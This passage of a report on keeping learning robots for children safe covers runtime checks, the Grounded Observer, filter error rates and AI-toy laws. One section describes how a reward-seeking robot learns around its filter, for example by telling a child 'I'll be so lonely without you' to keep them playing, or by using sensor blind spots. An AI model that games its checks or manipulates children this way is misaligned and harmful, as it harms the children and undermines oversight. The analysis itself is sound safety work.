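Tarakli and colleagues don't report any deliberate misteaching, but children had little opportunity for it in a 20-minute classroom session with adults nearby. Misteaching the robot would have been easy, and many eight-year-olds would find it funny. A child who knows the right answers only has to press the opposite button each time. This makes $p$ equal to zero, and the robot learns the wrong answers as efficiently as it would learn the right ones from an honest child.

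Adults have done much the same on a larger scale. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. In some of the worst posts, Tay was repeating phrases on request, so learning did not cause all of them.

Children can also be rough with robots without meaning to teach them anything. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić and colleagues, 2015) describes children in a Japanese shopping mall who persistently blocked a robot's way, and some who insulted or hit it. The researchers reduced the abuse by having the robot predict when it was likely and move away before it started. That robot was not learning from the children, but a robot rewarded for time spent with people might have learned to seek out the groups that trapped it.

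At home, a brother or sister is the person most likely to teach the robot bad behaviour. Siblings in four of the ten families with the Misty robot had to take turns with it or fought over it. A button press doesn't identify who made it, so an older brother could spend ten minutes rewarding insults and leave his sister with a robot that had learned to insult her. Recognising each child's voice or face would help, but it would require storing more data about them. A simpler precaution is to let children's feedback change only things that can't do much harm, such as which dance the robot performs, and to require an adult's approval for the rest.

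## The case for an independent check on every action

An older brother can teach a robot to insult his sister only if the robot is free to say whatever it has learned. A separate runtime check can prevent this while still letting the policy learn. The check screens every action but does not itself learn from the child. Because it never changes, tests of it before delivery stay valid, as they do for a frozen policy. It also won't start skipping proposals, as the teacher in the food-chain study did when her robot sent her eight a minute.

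Engineers can prove that such a check works for some physical limits. The proofs depend on assumptions that are reasonable for a robot arm but much harder to meet in a conversation.

### A check that plans ahead

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to build a check, called a shield, that acts before anything has gone wrong. Engineers write the limit in a formal language and supply a rough model of what the surroundings can do. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings make any move the model allows, the controller replies with an action, and the controller loses if the limit is ever broken. The program works backwards from the losing positions to find every position from which the surroundings could force a loss. The shield blocks any action that might lead to one of these positions and lets the learner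 choose freely among the rest.

Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in every second, and there may be no outflow. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. If it opened at 94 litres, the tank could take in 6 litres before the valve was allowed to close, and would be full. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, even though 94 litres is itself a safe level. Within such limits, a learner can learn which water levels use the least energy.

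A children's robot could have a limit of the same form, such as "after the child says stop, start no new game for ten minutes". The shield would need a timer and a reliable way to recognise the word "stop", but not access to what the robot had learned about games.

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the learner's choice if that choice is unsafe. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* (2023) also lists projection, which changes an unsafe action into a nearby safe one. For instance, if a robot chose to move too fast, projection would reduce its speed to the highest safe one.

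If the shield replaces an action, the designers must decide what reward the learner gets for its rejected proposal. They can penalise it or give it the reward for the replacement action. The second method doesn't discourage unsafe proposals, because the shield turns each of them into a safe action. Even with penalties, Alshiekh and colleagues warn, unsafe actions may remain in the final policy, so the shield has to stay on permanently. After a month of learning, a home robot might be safe only because of its shield. An update that disabled the shield by mistake would then expose the child to any unsafe actions left in the policy.

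The guarantee holds however badly the system learns, but only if the model of its surroundings is right. The program that builds the shield counts any event the model rules out as a win for the controller, so the shield doesn't protect against such events. If the pipe to the tank could deliver 3 litres a second instead of the 2 in the model, the shield would still let the valve open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow.

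### An arm that slows near a child

Other physical limits concern quantities that change smoothly, such as the distance between a robot's hand and a child. For these, engineers can use a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Suppose the hand must stay at least 20 cm from the child. If $d$ is the distance between them in metres, then

$$h = d - 0.2$$

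The check limits how fast $h$ may shrink:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

$h$ is allowed to fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly near it, and not at all at the edge itself. As long as the robot obeys this rule, $h$ can approach zero but never drop below it.

If the child moves towards the hand at speed $w$, the highest speed at which the hand may move towards the child is

$$v_{\max} = \alpha\,(d - 0.2) - w$$

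If $\alpha = 2$ per second and the child is sitting still, the hand may approach at up to 1.6 metres per second from a metre away and 0.4 from 40 cm away, and it must stop at 20 cm. If the child reaches out at 0.5 metres per second, the limit at 40 cm becomes −0.1, so the hand must back away. The learned policy can output any speed, and the check replaces it only if it exceeds the limit.

A predictive safety filter simulates the next few moments before each action and checks whether the robot could still avoid a violation afterwards. Suppose the policy commands the hand to move at 0.8 metres per second for a tenth of a second, and the arm can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The hand would travel 8 cm and then need 16 cm to stop, a total of 24 cm. If the child is sitting still 50 cm away, the hand has 30 cm before it reaches the margin, so the filter allows the move. A tenth of a second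 later only 22 cm are left, which is too little for another such move, so the filter brakes. If the filter had to assume that the child might lean in at half a metre per second, the child could cover another 25 cm while the hand moved and braked, so the filter would have blocked the first move too.

Both methods need a correct model of how the robot moves. The barrier formula above assumes that the hand can change speed instantly, which no motor can do, so a real design has to include the braking distance. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework* similarly criticizes ATACOM, the method that kept simulated air-hockey arms within their limits, for requiring an accurate model of the robot or near-perfect control of its movements, which may be hard to achieve outside a laboratory.

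The sensors have to be reliable too. If a camera overestimates the distance by 10 cm, the hand will stop 10 cm from the child instead of 20, and the check will not detect a violation. The camera may also miss a toddler under a blanket.

The robot also needs a safe fallback that it can always carry out when the check rejects a proposed action. For an arm, this is usually to stop, but stopping is the wrong response if the arm has trapped a child's fingers against a table. Backing away from a reaching child isn't always possible either, because there may be a wall behind the robot's hand.

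Robot safety standards fit this kind of check well. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, requires makers to assess hazards such as collisions and wrong autonomous decisions, and it treats control of speed and force as safety functions. But it mostly covers physical harm, which is a small part of the worry for a machine like Kiwi, with its weak motors. It also excludes robot toys, so a talking bear can fall outside it.

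### When almost anything could upset a child

A strict shield must account for every outcome that is possible under its model. This is manageable for water in a tank, but almost any remark might upset some child, and so might silence. If the limit were "never upset the child" and the model were accurate about children, the shield would block every action.

Designers can instead accept a small probability of harm. Work on such guarantees continues, as in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), where an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a learner whose actions have partly random results. Over several weeks, however, small probabilities add up. Suppose a shield allows any action with at most a 0.1% chance of upsetting the child, and the robot takes 50 actions a day at that level of risk. Over 28 days, the chance of at least one upset is

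$$1 - 0.999^{1400} \approx 75\%$$

To keep the risk for the whole month below 1%, the shield would have to limit each action's risk to about one in 140,000, and nobody can estimate a child's reactions that precisely.

Another approach is to check the robot's own words and actions, which are easier to inspect than the child's feelings. According to a review of such methods by Ramnauth and colleagues, GuardAgent turns written safety requirements into code that checks what a language model plans to do. VeriGuard first verifies a policy of permitted actions, then checks each action against it. Both require engineers to state the rules precisely, which is easier for "do not delete this file" than for "do not discourage this child".

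### The Grounded Observer

Ramnauth and colleagues designed the Grounded Observer for social rules that are too vague to state this precisely. A base model, such as a language model, proposes a reply. Other programs turn the reply and the conversation so far into numbers, for example an estimate of how frustrated the user is. The observer then checks these numbers against a set of rules, each with its own tolerance.

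A reply that breaks a rule by less than the tolerance can go ahead, and the base model receives a correction for next time. If the reply breaks the rule by more, the observer rejects it, returns an explanation of what was wrong, and has the base model write another. The designers can limit the number of attempts and prepare a fallback for when the attempts run out. The observer can also reject a reply when its confidence in the assessment is low or when two rules conflict.

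Suppose the user's frustration is 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is high enough to trigger a rule that replies must show empathy. The rule requires an empathy score $\tau$ of 0.50. If a reply $a$ has an empathy score $e(a)$, its shortfall is

$$\delta = \tau - e(a)$$

and the observer accepts it only if $\delta$ is no greater than the tolerance $\epsilon$. A reply that scores 0.21 has a shortfall of 0.29, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the observer rejects it. A reply that scores 0.47 falls short by only 0.03 and passes. With a tolerance of 0.01, the observer would reject both.

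The calculation is exact, but its inputs are estimates. If empathy scores are typically wrong by 0.1, it hardly matters whether the tolerance is 0.01 or 0.05. A response with a high score may also not be what the child needs. "I'm so sorry, that sounds really hard" is very empathetic, but a child who is frustrated because the robot keeps talking needs it to be quiet.

The rules can take account of a whole conversation. As a possible extension, Ramnauth and colleagues describe a tutor that keeps a running score $n_t$ of how negative its recent remarks have been. Its safety margin is

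$$m_t = n_{\max} - n_t$$

While the margin is wide, the tutor may say that an answer is wrong and tell the child to try again. As the margin narrows, the observer allows only gentler corrections, and near zero it makes the tutor encourage the child. The rule for the arm works in much the same way, but limits speed instead of harsh remarks. This is one of the more promising ideas for limiting a trajectory, but it depends on measuring the right thing. For instance, a score based on tone would miss the harm if Kiwi politely kept setting games that were too hard.

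The Grounded Observer has no formal guarantee, because it depends on what its programs can detect. Ramnauth and colleagues warn that it may fail silently when those programs misread a user's mood or the social situation. Its rules may also be incomplete, and even perfect rules would not provide a fallback that is always safe in conversation. If a child tells the robot that someone has hurt her and the observer rejects every reply, changing the subject or saying nothing may also do harm.

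### Two uses with adults and one in a school

The system's first use was in small talk, which language models are bad at. In *More than Chit-Chat*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) had three volunteers hold 150 conversations with three language models told to chat casually. The models' replies were far wordier than the people's. They also became wordier, more specific and less coherent as a conversation went on, even though none of the models was learning. One volunteer felt that a model was leading the conversation "down a rabbit hole" by amplifying whatever mood the volunteer expressed.

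The researchers then had a second copy of one of these models, GPT-3.5, check the first copy's replies for length, tone, specificity, coherence and too many offers of help. Out of 250 replies, it let 42.4% through with a correction for next time and made the first copy rewrite 5.6%. To avoid long delays, it required rewrites sparingly, partly at random, and allowed at most three attempts, so it did not block every reply that broke a rule.

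The replies became more like the volunteers' own on all four qualities, according to the researchers' ratings. The observer's rules covered those same qualities, so this result shows that it could enforce its rules but not that the rules were right. Other people's reactions are better evidence of that. Of 25 adults who talked to a Jibo robot with and without the observer, 21 complained about the version without it, and 23 commented favourably on the version with it, for example by calling its replies natural or relevant. Another 100 adults who watched videos also preferred the version with the observer.

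The observer was not intended as a safety filter for children and would have been a poor one. It judged each reply from scores for the qualities on its list, without receiving the full text. A reply such as "Let's keep this our secret!" could have passed because it is short, cheerful, unspecific and, after a child's confession, on topic.

In *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2025), the robot spent a week in the homes of autistic adults to help them practise small talk. The participants enjoyed the training and got better at starting conversations and making eye contact. These results are for the training as a whole, and the observer was only one part of it.

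At home, the software also checked whether the robot should start a session. A camera counted the people in the room, and another program used sound to tell a conversation from a television. If several people seemed to be talking, the robot skipped the session. Ramnauth and colleagues conclude that doing nothing was often the robot's most important safety behaviour. A family could use the same check to keep a robot from interrupting dinner. Unlike an empathy score, the check depends on things sensors can detect fairly well.

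The use closest to that of a child with a learning robot was in a public school. For a month, a robot worked autonomously in a room where staff took pupils who were overwhelmed in class to calm down. The school taught kindergarten to fifth grade, and some pupils had diagnoses such as autism or post-traumatic stress disorder. The robot could chat, guide a breathing exercise, help a child notice their surroundings, or draw and tell stories with them.

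Each activity had its own observer, and a higher-level observer decided when to start, stop or switch activities. It could move from conversation to a breathing exercise if a child was stuck on one subject, or stop prompting a child who kept refusing to answer. Because the activities followed templates, the observers dealt more with timing than with wording. The right limits also changed with the child's state. An open question that suited a calm child might overwhelm an upset one, and the robot sometimes had to interrupt, which would ordinarily be rude.

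Delay was a problem in the school but had not been with adults. Several adults had found the robot's pauses thoughtful, even though some came from rewriting. Ramnauth and colleagues warn that a late reply to a child could seem dismissive and make things worse. A check on replies to an upset child therefore has to be quick as well as accurate.

The 2026 account of the school project describes its design but gives no figures on how the children fared, so it is evidence that engineers can run layered checks in a school for a month, but not that the checks prevented harm. In all three projects, the observer supervised a model without retraining it, and nothing suggests that the model retrained itself on its interactions with users. The projects are therefore evidence about filtering, but none of them tests a filter on a robot that learns while in use.

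### What a filter that is 99% accurate lets through

Suppose a robot gives a child 200 replies a day for 28 days, or 5,600 in all. One reply in 1,000 would be harmful, and the filter catches 99% of those. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much even a good filter leaves to chance. The robot would produce about 5.6 harmful replies in the month, and the chance that at least one gets past the filter is

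$$1 - (1 - 0.001 \times 0.01)^{5600} \approx 5.4\%$$

At this rate, more than 50 children in 1,000 homes would hear a harmful reply within four weeks. If the filter caught only 90% of harmful replies, each child would have about a 43% chance of hearing one in that time.

The filter will also block harmless replies. If it blocks 2% of them, it will needlessly interrupt the child about 112 times in the month, or four times a day. Only about one blocked reply in 20 would have been harmful, so parents who got an alert for each one would probably soon start ignoring the alerts.

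A stricter setting misses fewer harmful replies but blocks more harmless ones. If it caught 99.9% of harmful replies but blocked 10% of harmless ones, the chance that a child hears something harmful would fall to about 0.6%, but the robot would break off about 20 times a day. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest using several specialised observers, which could catch more kinds of harm. However, if any of three observers can block a reply and each wrongly blocks a different 2% of harmless ones, the child would experience about 330 interruptions in the month.

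Extra observers also help less if they all miss the same things. In the small-talk system, the observer and the speaker were copies of the same model. Much of the checking used other software, but an observer that relied on the model's judgement could easily miss what the speaker missed. A maker who wants an independent check should therefore use a separate program of a different kind.

The calculation treats misses as scattered at random over thousands of replies. But a filter that misses a sentence once will probably miss it every time. If the robot often says that sentence, the same child may hear it every evening.

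### How a robot can learn around its filter

The figures above also stay the same all month. That makes sense for a frozen model, but a robot that learns changes the mix of replies its filter has to judge.

Suppose a robot is rewarded for each minute a child plays with it, and it can respond in three ways when the child wants to stop. It can say goodbye, which earns nothing more. It can say "You're not allowed to go", which the filter always blocks and replaces with a goodbye. Or it can say "I'll be so lonely without you". The filter misses this because the words are affectionate, and it keeps the child playing for another five minutes.

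At first the robot tries all three replies equally often, so the filter catches half of the manipulative ones. The robot soon learns that only the lonely reply is rewarded. If it then picks that reply nine times in ten and otherwise chooses at random among the three, it will give the lonely reply about 93% of the time. The filter will then catch only about 3% of the manipulative replies, although its code has not changed. An engineer who tested the filter before delivery would have no warning of this drop.

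The robot doesn't have to intend deception or have information about the filter. It repeats what earned a reward, and harmful replies can earn one only if they get through. Penalising blocked proposals wouldn't help either, because the learner would give up "You're not allowed to go" sooner and still settle on the lonely reply.

Physical checks have the same weakness wherever the sensors have a gap. Suppose an arm earns more reward for tidying toys quickly, and its camera can't see the area behind its elbow. The check slows the arm near any child the camera can see, so movements through the blind area finish sooner, and the robot will learn to make them more often. A shield whose model and sensors are correct leaves no such gap, so there is good reason to use one wherever engineers can state the limit exactly.

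How quickly this would happen in a real home is unknown. The Grounded Observer's deployments provide no evidence on this, because the models it supervised were not learning from a reward. But the mechanism requires only a gap in the filter and a reward that harmful behaviour can earn.

Designers can avoid rewarding the robot for keeping a child in the room. They can also retest the filter every week on the robot's current replies, instead of relying on results from before delivery. For a few sensitive moments, such as goodbyes, a list of approved sentences is safer than a filter. The filter can then handle conversations that nobody could script in advance.

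An independent check works only if the child cannot change it. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest that a future version could treat users' feedback as changes to its rules and gradually learn how much weight to give each observer. That might suit an adult who finds the robot too cautious, but in a home with children, a boy who could no longer teach the robot to insult his sister could teach the check to allow it. A safer design would let the family make the rules stricter but never looser, so the worst a child could do is make the robot dull.

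## The case for withholding such robots until they can be approved

A filter that the child cannot alter still has to be tested on that child, and so does an approved list or a supervising parent. Some people therefore argue that makers should show that a robot stays within its limits before they sell it, and that children should go without it until then.

Steve Padilla, the state senator behind California's ban on talking toys, said that children "cannot be used as lab rats" (KTVU, *Experts warn against AI toys for kids*). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 867* (2026), quotes Californian paediatricians as writing that children should not be "the testing ground" for such products. These phrases are figurative when applied to a toy bear with a frozen language model, but nearly literal for a robot that learns by exploring. Kiwi,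 for example, learned that a game was too hard by giving it to a child and counting the mistakes.

The child bears the risk of this experiment without having chosen it. Parents can consent on the child's behalf, but only to risks that somebody can describe to them, and these risks are hard to describe before the robot has learned anything.

Waiting also has a drawback, though it looks fairly small for now. Children whose picture-book robot had learned from them did better on unfamiliar words than those whose robot followed a fixed curriculum. If the robot's learning caused that difference, a ban on such robots would deprive children of a real benefit. But a lasting fear or dependence may be harder to undo than a few missed words, which a child can pick up later. The evidence that a robot's learning in the field helps at all is also thin.

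### What California banned

Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 867 on 10 September 2026. It bans making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot, or offering one to a retailer. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions.

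The bill's age limit changed twice. It covered children aged 12 or younger when Padilla introduced it in January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill prohibiting sale of toys with companion chatbots (SB 867)* (2026), and everyone under 18 by May. The ban starts on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026), and ends on 1 January 2031. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order and for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater.

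The law doesn't cover video-game characters that can talk only about the game, or voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir up emotions. Families may keep the toys they already own. The law also excludes robots that aren't for play, but it is unclear whether that includes a machine like Kiwi, which taught arithmetic through games. The paediatricians wrote that the bill did not prohibit educational technologies, but the final text has no general exemption for them.

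The ban covers toys that hold conversations, whether or not they learn. Kiwi spoke prepared lines and took its answers through a touchscreen, so a company could probably go on selling a similar toy in California even though the toy rewrites its own policy. The storytelling robot ELLA had frozen models but held conversations, so the ban would probably cover it if somebody sold it as a toy. The word "adaptive" in the definition doesn't exclude ELLA, because a frozen model also adapts each reply to what the child has just said.

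The definition may even cover a toy that says only lines people have reviewed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes Hello Barbie, a doll Mattel released in 2015, which matched a child's words to thousands of prewritten lines and could bring up details from earlier conversations weeks later. The committee considered it far less dangerous than today's chatbot toys. But the law's definition doesn't depend on who wrote the replies, so a court could decide that a modern version of the doll is a companion chatbot.

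New York followed on 24 November 2026 with a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under, which takes effect on 22 February 2027. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that sellers face penalties of up to $15,000 a day. According to ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years* (2026), the law defines an AI companion as software designed to mimic an ongoing human relationship, for example by remembering conversations and asking about the user's feelings. This definition also depends on memory and conversation, not on whether the software is retrained.

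Common Sense Media gives parents less sweeping advice, recommending no AI toys for children aged five and under and "extreme caution" for those aged six to 12. It based this advice on tests of talking toys, so the advice is not evidence about the age at which a child could safely use a robot that learns. A quiet robot that keeps raising the difficulty of its games might do more harm to an anxious nine-year-old than to a cheerful four-year-old.

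### A date instead of a test

Neither ban withholds toys until they can be approved, because neither gives a maker any way to get approval. According to the National Law Review, content filters, parental controls and session limits would not make a covered toy legal in California. A maker can comply only by changing the toy so that it no longer fits the definition. California's ban ends on 1 January 2031, even if nobody has shown that any such toy is safe.

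Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), testimony from a free-market think tank, objects mainly that the ban only postpones the safety question. It argues that in 2031 lawmakers will be no closer to a standard and may face an industry that has stopped investing. It also argues that makers lose their reason to compete on safety, since no level of safety makes the product legal. The testimony addresses the version of the ban for under-18s, but neither argument depends on the age.

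The point about competition is only partly right. Companies can still compete to make toys outside the definition, such as dolls with a few recorded phrases, which are easier to review. But they lose the reward for building a better filter or a better-behaved learner. The point about standards is more serious. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes the ban as a "pause button" that allows time to write protections, but the law doesn't require anyone to write them.

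New York at least plans to use its ban to study the toys. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* says a task force will examine how they affect children's development. But The Toy Association's *AI in Toys* (2026), describing the bill in March, said the study committee would start only after four years. If that is still the plan, the committee will have about a year to produce results before the ban ends.

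California's law could also hinder research, because it forbids any "person" to manufacture a covered toy and makes no exception for researchers. A university laboratory that built a talking bear for a study might therefore break the law, unless a court decided that a prototype is not a product. If this risk deterred researchers, the ban would delay some of the work that could show when to end it.

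The Reason Foundation would prefer AI toys to be regulated as California regulates other toys, by identifying hazards, setting standards and holding makers to them. This works well for lead in paint, which a laboratory can measure. The Toy Association, which opposes moratoriums, has developed voluntary guidelines for its industry. Federal regulators are unlikely to do more soon. In February 2026 Peter Feldman, the acting head of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, told toy makers that his agency deals with physical injury and is not authorised to evaluate psychological harm, and that he was looking to industry to set standards (Feldman, 2026, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*).

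Maryland legislators proposed something closer to approval. Crowell & Moring's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026) reports that their bill would have required a safety assessment before a toy went on sale, backed by independent audits from a state panel. The maker would have had to repeat the assessment every year and after any significant change to the AI, according to a note from the Maryland General Assembly. The bill died, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* (2026). On the day Newsom signed California's toy ban, he also signed SB 1119, which requires companion chatbot operators to commission independent child-safety audits and assess their risks every year, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). From 2027, then, a company that passes its audits could offer children a chatbot on a tablet but could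 not sell a toy containing the same chatbot.

The Maryland rule shows why approval is awkward for a robot that learns. If each night's new policy counted as a significant change, 1,000 robots used for 41 days would need 41,000 assessments. If no single night's change were large enough to count, a robot's behaviour could change a great deal in a month without anyone having to assess it again.

### European rules for products that keep learning

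European Union law deals with this problem more directly, in three regulations that overlap.

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which includes behaviour that changes through learning. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable from the way the behaviour is meant to evolve. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep this data for a year in case an authority asks for it. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe.

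Another rule requires the maker to set the limits of the safety functions, and forbids the machine and its operators to change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This resembles an independent check that the child cannot weaken.

Kiwi would have easily met some of these requirements. Its weak motors gave it a small movement space, and its task was to run number games at five levels. But a robot could give a child games that were too hard every day for a month and stay within both limits. The rule on correction might have been harder for Kiwi to meet, because its designers kept it off the internet and a repair would probably have needed a visit. The regulation requires makers to reduce psychological stress from interacting with a machine, but this requirement is in a passage about moving parts, so it is an uncertain basis for a rule about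 games that discourage children.

It is unclear how many children's robots the Machinery Regulation covers. More specific product laws replace it for the risks they address, so toys fall mainly under the toy rules. The regulation also excludes many household appliances and much information technology equipment that other EU laws cover. It is more likely to cover a moving robot sold to schools for teaching than a talking bear or a tabletop robot for the home.

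The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate learning outcomes in schools, even when the results are used only to steer a pupil's learning. A robot that marked a pupil's answers and then chose the next level would probably count as high-risk on this ground if a company sold it to schools, but probably not if it were used at home.

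A different test applies to toys, whose AI counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the toy before sale and the AI is either a safety component or the toy itself. Under the toy rules, makers can often assess their own products if they follow published standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A chatbot in a toy bear could therefore be high-risk or not, depending on whether the bear needs outside assessment and what role the chatbot plays in it.

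If a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, the maker must reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into its later inputs. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. For Kiwi, the maker could cover every policy the robot could learn, without listing them, by specifying the formula it uses to revise its estimates and the five levels it chooses among. Describing its performance in advance would be harder, because performance depends on the child.

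The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, such as those in schools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from their faces or voices in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The robot that Gordon and colleagues tested in the United States, which taught children Spanish, was rewarded partly for the children's positive facial expressions. A company that sold a copy to a European preschool would probably break this rule, however carefully it had bounded the learning. The Act also bans systems that exploit children's age to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. This ban could apply to a robot that learned to keep children playing by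 sounding lonely, but an authority would have to show the harm.

The new Toy Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, comes closest to addressing the worry about talking and learning toys. It covers toys for children under 14 and counts mental health as part of health, so makers of digital toys must consider risks to it where relevant. It contains no special procedure for a toy whose policy changes every day. It applies from 1 August 2030, and the 2009 toy directive remains in force until then.

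### Approving a plan of changes

Medical device regulators have more experience approving products that will later change. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a device together with a *predetermined change control plan*. The maker can then change the device as the plan allows without applying again. Congress wrote the FDA's power to approve these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued guidance for devices with AI in 2024.

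The plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change, including whether the software will make it automatically and whether it will be the same on every device or vary by patient. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks. The FDA expects the changes to be specific enough to test and to keep the device within its intended use.

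A toy would not need such a plan because it isn't a medical device, though a robot sold to treat autism might be one. The method could still serve as a template. A plan for Kiwi might allow the difficulty learner to change its preferred level for a game by at most one step each night. It might also require the robot to return to the previous night's policy if the child failed more than a fifth of the day's games.

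Such a test would have to work with very little data. Kiwi's children played about 13 games in a session, so the rule would allow two failures. Suppose the robot has adopted a policy under which the child fails 40% of games. The chance that the policy passes after one session is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{13}{k}\,0.4^k\,0.6^{13-k} \approx 6\%$$

The test would therefore usually catch a bad policy within a day. But a policy under which the child fails only 15% of games, which the plan is meant to allow, would break the rule in about 31% of sessions, so the robot would keep undoing good changes. Waiting for several sessions would reduce these false alarms, but the child would spend longer with any bad policy.

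Makers of medical devices can often test a new version before any patient encounters it. If a program looks for tumours in scans, for example, its maker can run the new version on thousands of stored scans with known answers. The maker of a robot that adapts to one child cannot do this, because there are no records of that child's future reactions.

### What an ethics board requires

Researchers who put robots in children's homes already have to justify the experiment to others. In the United States, an institutional review board, a committee that includes people from outside the research project, must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts. Many universities apply the same rules to other research too. The board checks that the researchers have reduced the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits. The rules for children are stricter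 when the risks exceed those they ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations.

Parents must give permission, and children who are old enough must normally give their assent. Under the federal rules, a child who merely fails to object has not assented. Families can withdraw at any time without penalty. This standard suggests that when a child says "No Kiwi", as the boy did, researchers should ask what he is refusing and be ready to take the robot away at once.

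A board can also require stopping rules, which are conditions set in advance for ending the study for one child or for everyone. For a learning robot, one rule might end a child's participation after two days of clear objection, and another might halt learning in every home if one robot frightened a child in a way researchers had not foreseen. Researchers must promptly report unexpected problems that put participants or others at risk, and the board can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

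The board must approve changes to the research beforehand, except where the researchers must act at once to remove an immediate hazard. In practice, it can approve the learning rule, the reward and the list of actions as parts of the study. The robot can then revise its estimates without a new application, but a sixth difficulty level or a different reward would need one. A stricter reading that required approval for every policy change would make a robot like Kiwi impossible to study, because its policy could change after every game.

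This is close to the AI Act's exception for changes fixed in advance and to the FDA's plans. All of them can allow a policy that changes daily, if someone can describe beforehand what may change and how to recognise a bad result. A robot that learns to choose among a few approved options meets the first condition. That condition would be hard to meet for a talking robot that retrained its language model every night on a child's conversations, because "the model may say different things" is too vague to test.

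Ethics boards also rely on conditions that don't hold for robots sold to the public. The Kiwi and ELLA studies each involved fewer than 20 families, but a company with 100,000 robots in homes could not know every family. Selling a product is also not normally research, so no board would have to approve it. A regulator could adopt part of the boards' method by letting a maker start with 50 homes and expand to 500 only after outside reviewers had read the reports of harm. The maker and the reviewers would have to agree on what counted as harm before the first robot went out.

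## Whether harm to a child can be stated as a limit

A maker and an outside reviewer could probably agree quickly on a limit on how hard a robot's arm may press against a child's hand, but they could argue for years about when a child's fondness for the robot becomes dependence.

The five views on bounding a learning robot depend to different degrees on written definitions of harm. Approved lists and runtime checks depend on them most, and supervision by an adult depends on them least. Freezing a robot's policy keeps it constant without any definition, but testers still need one to judge whether that policy is acceptable. The case for withholding the robot is stronger when less of the harm can be written down, because nobody could say what test the robot would have to pass.

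### From pinched fingers to lost friendships

Contact force is the easy case because an engineer can press the robot's hand against a sensor and compare the measured force with a maximum before the first sale. Simple hardware can add protection that doesn't depend on what the robot has learned. *Learning on the Job* (Del Duchetto and Hanheide, 2022) describes Lindsey, a guide robot in a museum in Lincoln, England, with collision sensors around its base and two emergency buttons that cut the power to its motors.

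Forbidden topics are nearly as easy. Testers can ask a toy about drugs or knives, read the transcripts and count the bad replies within days. Common Sense Media (2026) measured the share of unsuitable replies from talking toys in roughly this way. Deciding exactly what to forbid still takes judgement, because a ban on talking about death would stop a toy from describing a murder, but also from answering a child whose grandmother has just died.

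A program can count possible instances of discouragement and flattery, but it can't tell what they mean. It can record how often a robot praises a wrong answer or how many games a child fails in a row, but three failures may motivate one child and discourage another. A drawing has no right answer, so the program can't even separate praise from flattery. A teacher could look for the effect on the child instead. Every Friday, with the robot out of the room, she could offer the child a choice between an easy puzzle and a hard one and note which the child picks. After five or six Fridays she might see a large change, though she couldn't be sure that the robot had caused it.

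*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures a model's propensity, meaning how it uses manipulative tactics, separately from its efficacy, meaning how far it changes what people believe and do. Its experiments involved people in the US, the UK and India and covered public policy, finance and health. The same distinction applies to flattery. A runtime check could limit the tactic immediately by blocking praise for wrong answers, much as the Grounded Observer's rules could limit harsh remarks. Measuring the effect on a child takes weeks and requires a person who knows the child, and a robot could follow the rule about tactics and still have that effect.

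Dependence, secrecy and displaced friendships are even harder to state as limits, because they occur in the child's life rather than in what the robot says. Parents could note how upset a child gets when the robot is away, and teachers could note whom she plays with at break. But children's friendships also change without a robot. The Qrobot trial needed eight weeks and a comparison group of children without the robot to detect a fall in social motivation, which had already happened by then.

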